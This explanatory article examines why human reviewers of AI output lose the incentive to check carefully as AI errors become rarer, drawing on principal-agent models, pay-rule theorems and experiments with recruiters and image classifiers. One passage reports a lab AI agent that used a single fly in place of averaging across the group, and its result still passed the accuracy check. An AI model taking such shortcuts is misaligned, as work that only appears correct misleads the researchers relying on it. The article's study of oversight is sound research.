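# Incentive problems in sustaining human oversight of AI systems within organisations

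## What human oversight asks of an organisation, and where incentives enter

Human oversight of AI means giving a person, the reviewer, the job of checking what an AI system produces or does, and then approving, correcting or stopping it. Companies, hospitals and public agencies use it where software drafts decisions or takes actions, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. How carefully the reviewer checks depends partly on skill and tools, and partly on what the reviewer gains or loses by checking carefully. Economists call questions about such gains and losses incentive problems.

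Suppose a company hands its supplier payments to an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human involvement. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders, updates suppliers' bank details and proposes about 200 payments a day, each of which a clerk must approve before any money moves. Checking a proposal properly takes her two minutes, because she has to open the order, the delivery note and the supplier's earlier invoices. Glancing at the summary and clicking "approve" takes ten seconds. Proper checks would take six hours and forty minutes of her day, while glancing takes about half an hour and leaves her the rest for answering suppliers' queries, which is also her job. Her manager judges her on proposals cleared and queries answered. When she approves a wrong payment, the mistake comes to light weeks later in another department, if at all,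 and nobody tells her.

Oversight can fail even when the reviewer isn't lazy. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who approve prompt after prompt to keep an AI agent running until they stop paying close attention, which is known as "approval fatigue". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the wider condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any particular failure reveals it.

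### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 interdisciplinary seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines human oversight as "deliberate human activity" meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, the organisation has to assign particular people to it, train them and give them a place in its structure. Under this framework, oversight is effective to the degree that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

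By that standard, the clerk's 200 approvals by themselves show only nominal oversight, which exists in procedures and records. Effective oversight catches and corrects errors. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) makes the same distinction using the example of a pause button, which helps only if the user can tell what the AI agent has done and when to press it.

Oversight takes several forms. A reviewer can approve each action in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as the strongest and slowest kind of control, but one that degrades into rubber-stamping when volume rises. A reviewer can also watch the system run and step in when something looks wrong, as the supervisor of a fleet of driverless cars does, or check the work afterwards. Passi and Singh add "steering", their term for setting an AI agent's limits and instructions before it starts.

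Reviewing an AI system's work afterwards can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the final numbers passed the laboratory's accuracy check. The researchers found the fault only because they went back through the agent's steps. Passi and Singh also cite a test in which five cooperating AI agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages came to 7,230 words, which would take someone about half an hour to read.

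The forms also differ in what they reveal about the reviewer. An approval records the decision but almost none of the reasoning behind it. When no one intervenes in a monitored system, the system may have worked flawlessly, or the person assigned to watch it may have been absent. A signed review doesn't show how many of the 7,230 words the reviewer read.

### Who delegates to whom

The clerk is one link in a chain, and the people along it want different things and see different things.

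| Party | Wants | Sees | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and regulator | Few harmful errors, and someone answerable for them | Incidents that become public; documents the company supplies | Set duties, investigate, fine |
| Board | Profit and no scandal | Summaries from managers and auditors | Set budgets and policy, replace managers |
| Manager | Targets met within budget | Work completed, queue lengths, some complaints | Set quotas and staffing, appraise reviewers |
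| Reviewer | A good appraisal, a tolerable day, work to be proud of | The AI's proposal, plus whatever evidence she opens | Approve, correct, stop, escalate |
| AI system | No stake in pay or standing | Data and tools the company connects to it | Act within its permissions |

Oversight is messier in real organisations, where it takes several forms. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, where developers look for problems across many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, where officers enforce laws and contracts. One person can also hold two roles. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and corrects its mistakes is both its user and its overseer. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same overlap in people who work with AI agents, who must finish their own task while judging whether each step is safe.

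Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed vertical structures like this one as a set of relations between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. An agent here is a person or an organisation, never an AI agent. The clerk is her manager's agent, the manager is the board's, and the board answers to shareholders and, less directly, to the public. Each level has less evidence than the one below it about how well anyone checked. The clerk knows whether she opened the delivery note, her manager knows that she cleared the queue, and the board may know only that the company has a review process. The supplier whose money went to a fraudster's account is outside the chain.

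### Hidden effort

Delegation causes problems only when the parties' interests conflict and one side cannot perfectly observe what the other does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular introduction to the work behind that year's economics prize, explains this with the example of car insurance. Full cover may make drivers careless. An insurer that could see every careless act would refuse to pay for the resulting losses. Since it can't, it leaves part of each loss with the driver.

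Moral hazard is the name for what happens when both are present: someone whose effort is hidden, and who does not bear the full cost of failure, supplies too little of it. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, sets out the standard model. The agent chooses a level of effort *e*, which the principal cannot see and which costs the agent *c(e)*. The principal sees only a result,

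*x = e + ε*,

where *ε* stands for everything outside the agent's control, such as luck or errors of measurement. The principal pays *s(x)*, a sum that can depend on the result. The agent then picks the effort that gives the highest expected value of

*u(s(x)) − c(e)*,

where *u* is how much the agent values the pay. If pay is flat, extra effort raises the cost and leaves the pay where it was, so the agent gives only what she would have given anyway. If pay follows results she works harder, but now she carries the risk of bad luck, and a cautious person wants compensation for that.

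"Effort" covers more than hard work, and Holmström warns against reading the word literally. For the clerk it includes concentration, queries left unanswered, and an awkward conversation when she holds up a payment that a colleague wants out today. All of this is oversight effort, and her employer sees almost none of it. Holmström's "informativeness principle" explains why the figures her employer does have are of so little use. An extra measure is worth using in a contract only if it adds information about what the agent did. The number of proposals cleared is no evidence that she opened the files, and a very high number suggests that she didn't. A wrong payment would be evidence, though noisy, but it comes to light late and nobody connects it to her.

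Plenty of people do careful work without being paid for each error they find, and Holmström's model allows for this. Holmström assumes that effort is costly "at least beyond some base level", and a conscientious reviewer has a high base level. But reviewing 200 proposals a day can require much more effort than she gives freely. Even then, the organisation does not necessarily need to offer a bonus. After 25 years of work on the subject, Holmström concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional, and that it is sometimes best to have no performance pay at all.

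### Not knowing how, not being able to, having no reason to

Incentives are only one reason why oversight fails. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four things an effective overseer must have: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive), and intentions that fit the role. They write that someone unwilling to make the necessary effort is ineffective even with the other three in place.

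An organisation looking for a remedy can sort these conditions into three kinds of failure. In a knowledge failure, the reviewer doesn't know what an error looks like or what to do about one. In an ability failure, she knows but lacks the time, information or authority to act. In an incentive failure, she knows how to act and is able to, but lacks sufficient reason. These categories can overlap: Gaube and colleagues list willingness as part of a reviewer's capability to intervene, alongside authority and skill, and count effort and reputational harm among the factors that affect whether an intervention is feasible. Treating motive separately is still useful, because a course on spotting fraud won't help a clerk who can already spot it but lacks a reason to act.

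One way to identify an incentive failure is to ask whether the same person, with the same knowledge and tools, would catch more errors if catching them mattered to her. Suppose fraudsters have been changing suppliers' bank details a few days before large payments, and the clerk has never heard of the trick. Raising the stakes won't help her spot it, so this is a knowledge failure. Suppose instead that she knows the trick but cannot open the record of past bank details, or that the queue has grown to 600 proposals a day, which would take twenty hours at two minutes each. This is an ability failure, because she couldn't do the checks however motivated she was. Finally, suppose she has the knowledge, the access and the original 200 proposals, and her manager tells her that one of today's payments is fraudulent and that finding it is the most important thing she will do this week. If she finds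 it but would have approved it yesterday, the failure was one of incentives.

The comparison has to hold other things constant. If a clerk responds to higher stakes by staying until midnight, she has more time to review, which is a matter of ability. She could also catch the fraud by refusing everything. Every reviewer makes two kinds of mistake. A miss lets a harmful action through, and a false stop blocks an acceptable one. If the clerk catches more fraud only because she stops more of everything, she is more suspicious but isn't checking more carefully.

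Incentive failures can also affect people who care deeply about their work. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, doing either task well makes it harder to do the other. Gaube and colleagues make a similar point about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs over critical engagement.

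### Attention has a price

Much of the research on oversight attributes its failures to cognitive limits, which makes incentives a side issue. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI erodes the abilities that oversight needs, and they recommend deliberate points of friction in the software, staff rotation and practice to maintain skills. No reward will fully restore the attention of a clerk who has gone numb by her 150th approval.

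But the two explanations overlap, because attention takes effort. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad follows for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues accept that this could be read as either a loss of self-control or a drift in the person's intentions. Fatigue makes each careful check harder, so a reward that was enough in the morning may not be enough by late afternoon. Weak incentives also reduce attention, since people seldom fight boredom to do something nobody will notice.

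A ten-second approval looks the same in the data whether the clerk was exhausted or had decided that the file wasn't worth opening. To separate the two causes, someone would have to change what the clerk stands to gain from catching an error while keeping the workload fixed, then change the workload while keeping that gain fixed. Field evidence is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work in the area is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and that research has only begun to look at how people oversee AI in their actual jobs. The lack of field evidence is a bigger problem for studying incentives than for studying eyesight or memory, because a volunteer in an experiment has no manager tracking the backlog.

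Many plans for keeping AI safe assume that the human reviewer is effective. Gaube and colleagues report that people increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and "perhaps final" safeguard. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users, in an announcement quoted by Passi and Singh, that they were always in control because the system asks permission before it does anything of consequence. The protection this gives depends on the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer detects. Suppose 1 per cent of the payments proposed to the clerk are wrong, or ten in a five-day week. One gets through if she catches 90 per cent of them, and nine get through if she catches 10 per cent. Her manager would see nine stopped payments in the first case and one in the second, and could easily think the second week was better if he didn't know how many errors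 there were to begin with.

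## Why a reviewer has less reason to check as AI errors become rarer

Suppose the company replaces its payments agent with a better one, and the share of wrong proposals falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. At 1 per cent, a clerk who checked everything properly would find an error every three hours and twenty minutes of checking, on average. At 0.1 per cent, it would take her more than thirty-three hours. Her skill hasn't changed and a wrong payment does as much damage as before, but each check is now a tenth as likely to catch one.

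### The reviewer's choice of effort

Yin, Su and Li (2026) model this situation in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The AI's output is wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0, accepting whatever the AI proposes, and 1, checking everything. If the output is wrong, she catches and corrects the error with probability *q(e)*, which rises with effort. Effort places a burden *c(e)* on her, and each additional unit of effort adds at least as much burden as the one before.

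An error survives only if the AI makes it and she misses it, so the final output is correct with probability

*1 − p(1 − q(e))*.

Now let *R* be what she gains from each correct final output. It could be a bonus, or the money value to her of a better appraisal. Her expected payoff from one item is

*R[1 − p + p q(e)] − c(e)*.

Her effort affects only two terms, *pRq(e)* and *c(e)*. She keeps adding effort until the last bit brings in exactly what it costs:

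*p R q′(e) = c′(e)*,

where *q′* and *c′* are the rates at which the catch probability and the cost rise with effort. The error rate multiplies the whole left-hand side. When *p* falls to a tenth of its old value, so does the return on every bit of checking, while the cost on the right stays where it was.

To put this in dollars, let *q(e) = e* and *c(e) = e²/2*. A full check then costs the clerk 50 cents, about what two minutes are worth at 15 dollars an hour. Since *q′* is 1 and *c′* is *e*, the condition becomes *e = pR*, up to the maximum effort of 1. To get her to catch half the errors, which takes an effort of 0.5, the company has to set *R* to 0.5/*p*.

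| Error rate | *R* needed for *e* = 0.5 | Expected pay per item with no checking | Expected pay per item at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.50 | $4.75 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.50 | $49.75 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.50 | $499.75 |

At all three error rates, checking adds 25 cents to the clerk's expected pay and takes effort she values at 12.5 cents. She would get the rest of her expected pay for clicking "approve" without checking. That amount grows as the AI improves, because her employer can't tell an output she checked from one that was already right. With 200 proposals a day and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the company would be paying one clerk almost 100,000 dollars a day to catch half the errors.

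### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School analysed this problem in 2025 and named it the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, a firm may rationally limit or delay its use of advanced AI, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, even where a person and an AI together would give it the best results. It may also prefer a less reliable AI, because people stay more engaged when there are errors to find.

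Deliberately choosing a worse AI can reduce errors in the final output. If *R* stays at 5 dollars and the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time, *pR* equals 1, so the clerk checks fully and no errors get through. With a better AI that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, she puts in half the effort, and 5 per cent of the final outputs are wrong. At an error rate of 1 per cent she hardly checks, and 0.95 per cent are wrong. The final error rate falls again only because the AI itself makes so few errors. The example overstates the case for the worse AI because it assumes that full effort catches every error, which no real reviewer manages.

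*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal who wants effort from a human agent. This principal is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability and to leave the decision with the human. According to Susan Athey in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, being in charge motivates people to pay attention, which can be worth more to the firm than the AI's better judgement.

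Cachon argues in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. In the model, software that halves the cost of a check also halves the payment needed. But a tenfold fall in the error rate raises that payment tenfold, so the cost of a check would also have to fall tenfold to keep the payment the same. It also helps if the AI's errors are concentrated in predictable places. Suppose 1 per cent of all proposals are wrong, but every wrong one involves a new supplier, and new suppliers make up a tenth of the queue. The error rate among those proposals is 10 per cent, so a payment of 5 dollars on each is enough, compared with the 50 dollars needed before on every item.

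### Pay rules based on accuracy

A flat sum for each correct output is a crude way to pay anyone, and a cleverer rule might do better. Yin and colleagues prove two theorems about how much better. One covers linear rules, where each correct output adds the same amount to the reviewer's pay. To sustain any given level of effort from a reviewer who is neutral about risk, the expected payment must be at least

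*C × 1/p*,

where *C* is a constant that depends on the effort wanted. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case.

The other theorem covers every rule that depends only on which final outputs were correct and never pays less for more of them. Here the expected payment must be at least

*μ⁻¹(C log(1/p))*.

The function *μ* converts money into the reviewer's satisfaction, and *μ⁻¹* converts it back. For a risk-neutral reviewer the two functions are the same, and the bound is *C* log(1/*p*). As the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, 1/*p* grows a hundredfold while log(1/*p*) only triples. Both still grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero, and Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse.

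The two bounds differ because of the shape of the pay schedule. As final accuracy approaches 100 per cent, a reviewer's effort improves it less and less, so pay must rise more and more steeply with accuracy to keep her working. A linear rule has only one slope, so the company must apply the steepest slope it will need to the whole range, including the accuracy that the AI supplies by itself. A curved rule can stay nearly flat at low accuracy and rise steeply only near the top. Because its slope grows roughly in proportion to one over the remaining error, total pay grows with the logarithm of that ratio.

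These theorems also cover some familiar forms of quality control, such as random spot checks. Suppose the company examines one proposal in ten and pays only for those that turn out correct. A proposal picked at random contains an AI error with probability *p*, just like any other. The clerk's incentive to check falls to a tenth, so the payment for each examined proposal has to be ten times higher. The company needs fewer inspectors, but its expected spending on incentives stays the same.

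Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another has the same problem, because two clerks who approve everything will always agree. Yin and colleagues take the other reviewers' behaviour as given. This assumption is generous, since a clerk who corrects an error that her careless colleague let through would lose her payment for disagreeing. Yin and colleagues' own remedy is to plant known errors in the queue, so that the chance of encountering one no longer depends on how good the AI is.

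These results depend heavily on the assumption that payments can never fall below zero, which economists call limited liability. Without it, the company could pay the clerk a small fee per item and charge her 500 dollars for each miss. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, she would again choose an effort of 0.5, the expected charge would be 25 cents an item, and a fee of 37.5 cents would cover both the charge and her effort. The cost rises so steeply only because the company can't fine her for the one wrong item in a thousand and has to reward her for the 999 correct ones instead. But at 200 items a day, the clerk would owe 500 dollars about once a fortnight, and few people would take the job.

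Another assumption of the model is that reviewers know the AI's error rate and how much their effort improves the result, and that they care only about pay and effort. Real reviewers have to guess the error rate. In the dollar example, a clerk who believes it is half its true value puts in half the effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' misjudgements of an AI's capability determine whether a better AI leads to better joint performance.

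The general theorem also restricts companies less than it seems to, because its proof requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate, while a company can rewrite the rule whenever it installs a better AI. Suppose the error rate is 0.1 per cent and the clerk gets nothing per item, but 824 dollars for every week in which all 1,000 payments are right. She would again choose an effort of 0.5. She would earn the bonus in about 61 weeks out of 100, at an average cost of 500 dollars a week, compared with nearly 500,000 dollars under the per-item rule. If the error rate then fell to 0.01 per cent, the company would have to raise the weekly bonus to about 5,300 dollars, or judge her on ten weeks at a time.

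A bonus for a clean record can hold off the collapse in checking, but only with ever longer assessment periods. If a miss comes to light on Monday, the clerk has lost that week's bonus and has no reason to check anything until the following week. Everyone who shares in the bonus also has a reason to keep quiet about errors. The company must eventually find out whether each payment was right, and Yin and colleagues note that this is an expense on top of the pay.

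### How much checking is worth its cost

Less checking isn't always a failure. If errors are rare and cheap, a sensible organisation would want its reviewers to spend their time on something else. The test is to replace the reviewer's stake with the organisation's. If each miss costs the company *L*, the effort that serves the company and the clerk together satisfies

*p L q′(e) = c′(e)*,

which in the dollar example means *e = pL*, again up to 1.

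If each missed error causes a loss of 10,000 dollars and the error rate is 0.1 per cent, a full check prevents an expected loss of 10 dollars and costs 50 cents, so the clerk should check every proposal fully. But if she gains 5 dollars from each correct output, she will choose an effort of 0.005, on a scale where 1 is a full check, and catch one error in 200. If each miss caused a loss of only 100 dollars, the right effort would be 0.1, and the organisation would do well to have her look quickly at most proposals.

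The reviewer and the company want different amounts of effort because they have different amounts at stake, *R* and *L*. Rarer errors alone don't cause the disagreement. As the error rate *p* falls, the reviewer chooses to put in less effort, and once full checking is no longer worthwhile for the company, the effort it should want falls in the same proportion. A clerk with 5 dollars at stake on an item and a company with 10,000 dollars at stake would disagree about effort at any error rate low enough for her to cut corners.

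The gap does become more expensive to close as errors become rarer. Under a per-item rule, each extra dollar of *R* costs the company about a dollar an item. It raises the clerk's effort by *p*, which prevents an expected loss of *p* × *p* × *L*. If *L* is 10,000 dollars, this prevented loss exceeds a dollar only when the error rate is above about 1 per cent. Yet full checking is worth its cost down to an error rate of 0.01 per cent. Between those two rates, a company that can pay only by the item does best to add no accuracy payment and accept errors that careful checks would have prevented at a profit. In that range, the second of Bastani and Cachon's choices, relying on the AI and accepting its failures, is rational for the company but still wasteful.

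### Pride and duty

The reviewer in this model does only what she is paid to do. Many real reviewers would be ashamed to let a bad payment through, and Holmström's "base level" of effort allows for such people. Whether pride keeps them checking depends on what they take pride in.

Suppose the clerk minds each miss as much as losing *g* dollars. Her effort becomes *e = p(R + g)*, so a lower error rate weakens the effect of her concern and of her bonus in the same proportion. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, with *R* at 5 dollars, she would have to mind each miss as much as losing 495 dollars to reach an effort of 0.5.

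De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, reach a similar result in a different model. A professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, decides whether to do something risky on an AI's advice, and can check at a cost whether the AI has hallucinated. If harm follows, the professional suffers a personal loss through damage to reputation and concern for the people harmed. Where a check is accurate enough for its cost, the professional checks over a middle range of AI accuracy. Below that range the advice isn't worth following, and above it the professional follows the advice unchecked. A larger personal loss raises the upper limit, but never to 100 per cent. Suppose going ahead is worth 1 and would do harm half the time if nobody consulted the AI, a check costs 0.02 and exposes 80 per cent of hallucinations, and the AI's developer pays for damage to others.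 With a personal loss of 4, the professional stops checking once the AI is reliable more than 97.5 per cent of the time. Doubling that loss to 8 raises the limit to 99.2 per cent. De Chiara and colleagues also find that better underlying technology can lead professionals to stop checking when checks are still worth making.

Some people take pride in the checking itself. A clerk who would feel dishonest signing off a file she hadn't opened gets some value from each unit of effort, whether or not there is an error to find. If that value is *h*, her effort is *e = h + pR*. As errors vanish, her effort falls to *h* but no further. The Wharton summary warns that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from a model that leaves norms out. It depends on how large *h* is, and on whether someone who feels that way about ten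 files a day can feel it about 200.

### When passable work becomes cheap

AI also changes how much work it takes to do a job passably. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, consider a worker who can work carefully at a cost of *c_H* and always succeed, or do the minimum at a cost of *c_L* and succeed with probability *r*. The employer sees only the result and can't pay less than zero. Careful work earns the worker the success payment *w* minus *c_H*. Minimal work earns *rw* minus *c_L*. Careful work is therefore the better choice only if the payment for success is at least

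*(c_H − c_L) / (1 − r)*.

Fahn and colleagues assume that AI lowers the cost of both careful and minimal work, but lowers the cost of minimal work by more. Suppose careful work costs the worker 10 and always succeeds, while minimal work costs 6 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The employer must pay 20 for a success to make careful work worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost of careful work to 8 and of minimal work to 2, the employer must pay 30, because minimal work now saves the worker 6 instead of 4.

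Faced with that cost, the employer may stop asking for careful work. Suppose a success is worth 50 to the employer and the worker's alternatives are worth 9. Before AI, careful work leaves the employer a profit of 30. With AI, paying for careful work would leave only 20, so the employer switches to a flat wage of 11, accepts one failure in five and makes 29. The worker's net gain falls from 10 to 9. Both are worse off, even though the tool made every task easier. Fahn and colleagues explain that this happens because workers adopt tools such as chatbots on their own and employers can't easily stop them, so firms redesign the job around the tool.

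The same formula applies to the clerk. If minimal work means accepting the AI's output, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and the payment needed is *c_H − c_L* divided by *p*. This payment rises as the AI becomes more accurate, because *p* falls. It also rises if the AI can write a plausible review note in seconds, because that widens the gap between *c_H* and *c_L*. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in investment work. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed when the worker shirks, which raises the worker's "rent", the pay beyond what would be needed if effort were visible.

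The assumption about effort is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Fahn and colleagues base it on studies in which AI helped weaker performers most, in jobs such as writing and customer support. Those people were producing work, not reviewing it. Whether AI saves more effort on a passable review than on a careful one probably depends on the tool. Software that puts the old and new bank details side by side, for example, makes the careful check easier too.

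### Where checking stops altogether

In the dollar example, the clerk checks less and less but never stops entirely, because her first moment of attention takes almost no effort. When just opening a file takes real effort, as it often does, a reviewer can stop checking completely while errors are still fairly common.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and verify the result, or hand it over and accept the result unchecked. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task and how reliably they catch the AI's errors. In the paper's illustrative default parameters, the worker alone has a 75 per cent success rate and the AI has a 65 per cent success rate. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution.

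Small differences between workers can lead to very different behaviour. A worker who does the task herself raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, which is worth 1.4 to her. Suppose two workers are both poor at spotting AI errors, and doing the task costs one of them 1.35 and the other 1.45. The first does it herself, while the second hands it to the AI and doesn't check the result, because each unit of checking costs her 1 and returns at most about 0.63. The chance of success is 75 per cent with the first worker and 65 per cent with the second.

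Checking ability also has a threshold. A worker who can do the task at a cost of 1 does it herself until her checking ability reaches about 0.35 on Huang and colleagues' scale. Just above that point, she switches to the AI and checks its work at about three-quarters of the maximum effort, but she catches only 35 per cent of its errors, and overall success slips to about 74 per cent. The switch saves her some work but leaves the institution, which has more at stake in the result, slightly worse off.

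The change from verified to unverified delegation is steep but gradual. For someone who needs 2.5 to do the task herself, checking effort is zero at an ability of 0.17, 0.15 at 0.20 and 0.37 at 0.25. An organisation could therefore give two reviewers the same tool and instructions and find that only one of them checks because of a modest difference in skill.

These parameters describe an AI that fails about a third of the time. In the formula, the value of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so the thresholds move as the AI improves. If the worker with a task cost of 2.5 has a checking ability of 0.5, she checks with an effort of 0.67 when the error rate is 35 per cent, but has stopped checking entirely by the time the rate has fallen to 12.5 per cent.

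Human effort can also collapse suddenly. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a case in which effort adds value only when the AI fails. If each unit of effort then adds ten times as much value as the burden it places on the worker, people work fully until the AI is reliable 90 per cent of the time. Just past that point, their effort drops sharply and productivity falls, because in this model the lost effort outweighs the small gain in reliability.

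Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate their model from real work, using a dataset in which clinicians read chest X-rays with and without AI. Working alone, one clinician got all 14 possible findings right in 44.7 per cent of cases. With the AI, the clinician did so in 39.5 per cent of cases and spent about a third less time on each. The AI by itself did so in 36.8 per cent. From these figures they infer that the clinician was detecting only about 9 per cent of the AI's errors. They offer this as an illustration of the method, and it can't be more than that because the percentages correspond to 17, 15 and 14 cases out of 38. The clinician using the AI got only one more case right than the AI alone.

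## What experiments and usage data show about reviewers' effort

According to the model of a reviewer's effort, people should check less carefully when the AI is wrong less often, and more carefully when catching an error earns them more. The best evidence on both predictions comes from experiments in which hired participants did tasks with known answers, because in ordinary work nobody knows how many errors there were to catch.

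### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform and gave each of them 44 job applications for a software engineering post. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills that includes a mathematics test, so there was a right answer about whether each applicant's maths ability was above or below the required level. Dell'Acqua registered the hypotheses and main analyses before contacting any recruiters.

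The recruiters were randomly assigned to work alone or with recommendations from an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time or almost always. Those with an AI were told how accurate it was. All the recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback on every decision, and then made the 32 decisions that counted, without feedback. Each was paid their usual rate for one hour, which averaged $40.25, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They had plenty of time, since 44 applications at 20 seconds each take about 15 minutes.

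The table's figures for each AI are the average for recruiters who worked alone plus Dell'Acqua's estimate of that AI's effect. The score in the last column combines whether a decision was right with how confident the recruiter was in it.

| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | – | 72.3% | 7.08 |
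| About 75% | 30 seconds | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| About 85% | 19 seconds | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% | 19 seconds | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The effort model predicts a gap in this direction, because the weaker AI left more errors to find. But it doesn't explain why people with the weaker AI also spent 10 seconds longer than people with no AI, who had only their own reading to rely on. Perhaps it takes time to weigh a doubtful recommendation against one's own opinion. The extra time shrank from 12.5 seconds an application in the first half of the scored task to 7.8 in the second. Clicks, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, barely differed between the groups.

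Dell'Acqua also concludes that recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one, but the evidence is thin. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differ by one percentage point, and a gap of that size would turn up by chance about half the time. The gap on the ten-point scale is 0.2 points, which is borderline statistically significant. Dell'Acqua attributes much of the benefit of the weaker AI to experienced recruiters, but the estimates for less experienced recruiters are too imprecise to establish a difference.

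The accuracy of the AIs on their own makes it even harder to explain the result by reviewers' inattention. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time. Recruiters using that AI rejected about a quarter of its recommendations and were right 74 per cent of the time, so they rejected good advice more often than they corrected bad advice. Those using the weaker AI spent ten seconds longer on each application and were about as accurate as the AI they were checking.

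Both of these AIs were also wrong far more often than the payments agent. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the 1,440 scored decisions of 45 recruiters would have contained one or two AI errors, too few to analyse. Dell'Acqua varied the error rate, *p*, but kept the reward, *R*, constant, since everyone could earn the same bonus.

### Changing the reward

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, varied the reward. They start with someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Let *P_AI* and *P_H* be the chances that the AI and the person are right, *γ* the reward for a correct answer, *β* the penalty for a wrong one and *λ* the cost of the effort. The person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

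*P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)*.

Suppose a person earns 6 pence for a correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, and the effort of working out an answer is equivalent to losing a penny. Someone who would be right 80 per cent of the time is then better off accepting the answer of an AI that is right only 64 per cent of the time. An extra reward of *λ/P_H* for each correct answer the person works out removes this incentive to accept the less accurate answer. Here *λ* is the effort, valued at 1 penny, and *P_H* is the person's accuracy, 0.8, so the extra reward is 1.25 pence.

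Holstein and colleagues tested three pay schemes on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the picture themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. The second earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had classified the picture themselves. The third also earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 6 pence if they had classified the picture themselves and the AI had low confidence.

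Bonuses made participants much less likely to accept the AI's answer. Without a bonus, they accepted it 51 per cent of the time. The bonus on every picture cut that to 13 per cent, and the targeted bonus, which applied to only some pictures, cut it to 20 per cent. People with the targeted bonus put more effort into the pictures that carried extra money, accepting the AI's answer on 10 per cent of those and 45 per cent of the rest.

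The bonuses hardly changed overall accuracy, which was 64.3 per cent without a bonus, 63.2 per cent with a bonus on every picture and 65.3 per cent with the targeted bonus. The targeted bonus did raise accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent on pictures that people usually judge better than the AI, but it also slowed people down. Multiplying the averages suggests that those offered it got about 15 pictures right in their five minutes, compared with about 16 for people with no bonus.

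The bonus on every picture encouraged a kind of cheating in which participants who agreed with the AI chose to "solve" the picture anyway and gave the AI's answer. Holstein and colleagues put the rate of this behaviour at 45 per cent, against 17 per cent without a bonus, though some of those answers were probably honest agreement. Their scheme paid people for redoing the AI's work, which is easier to fake than finding its mistakes.

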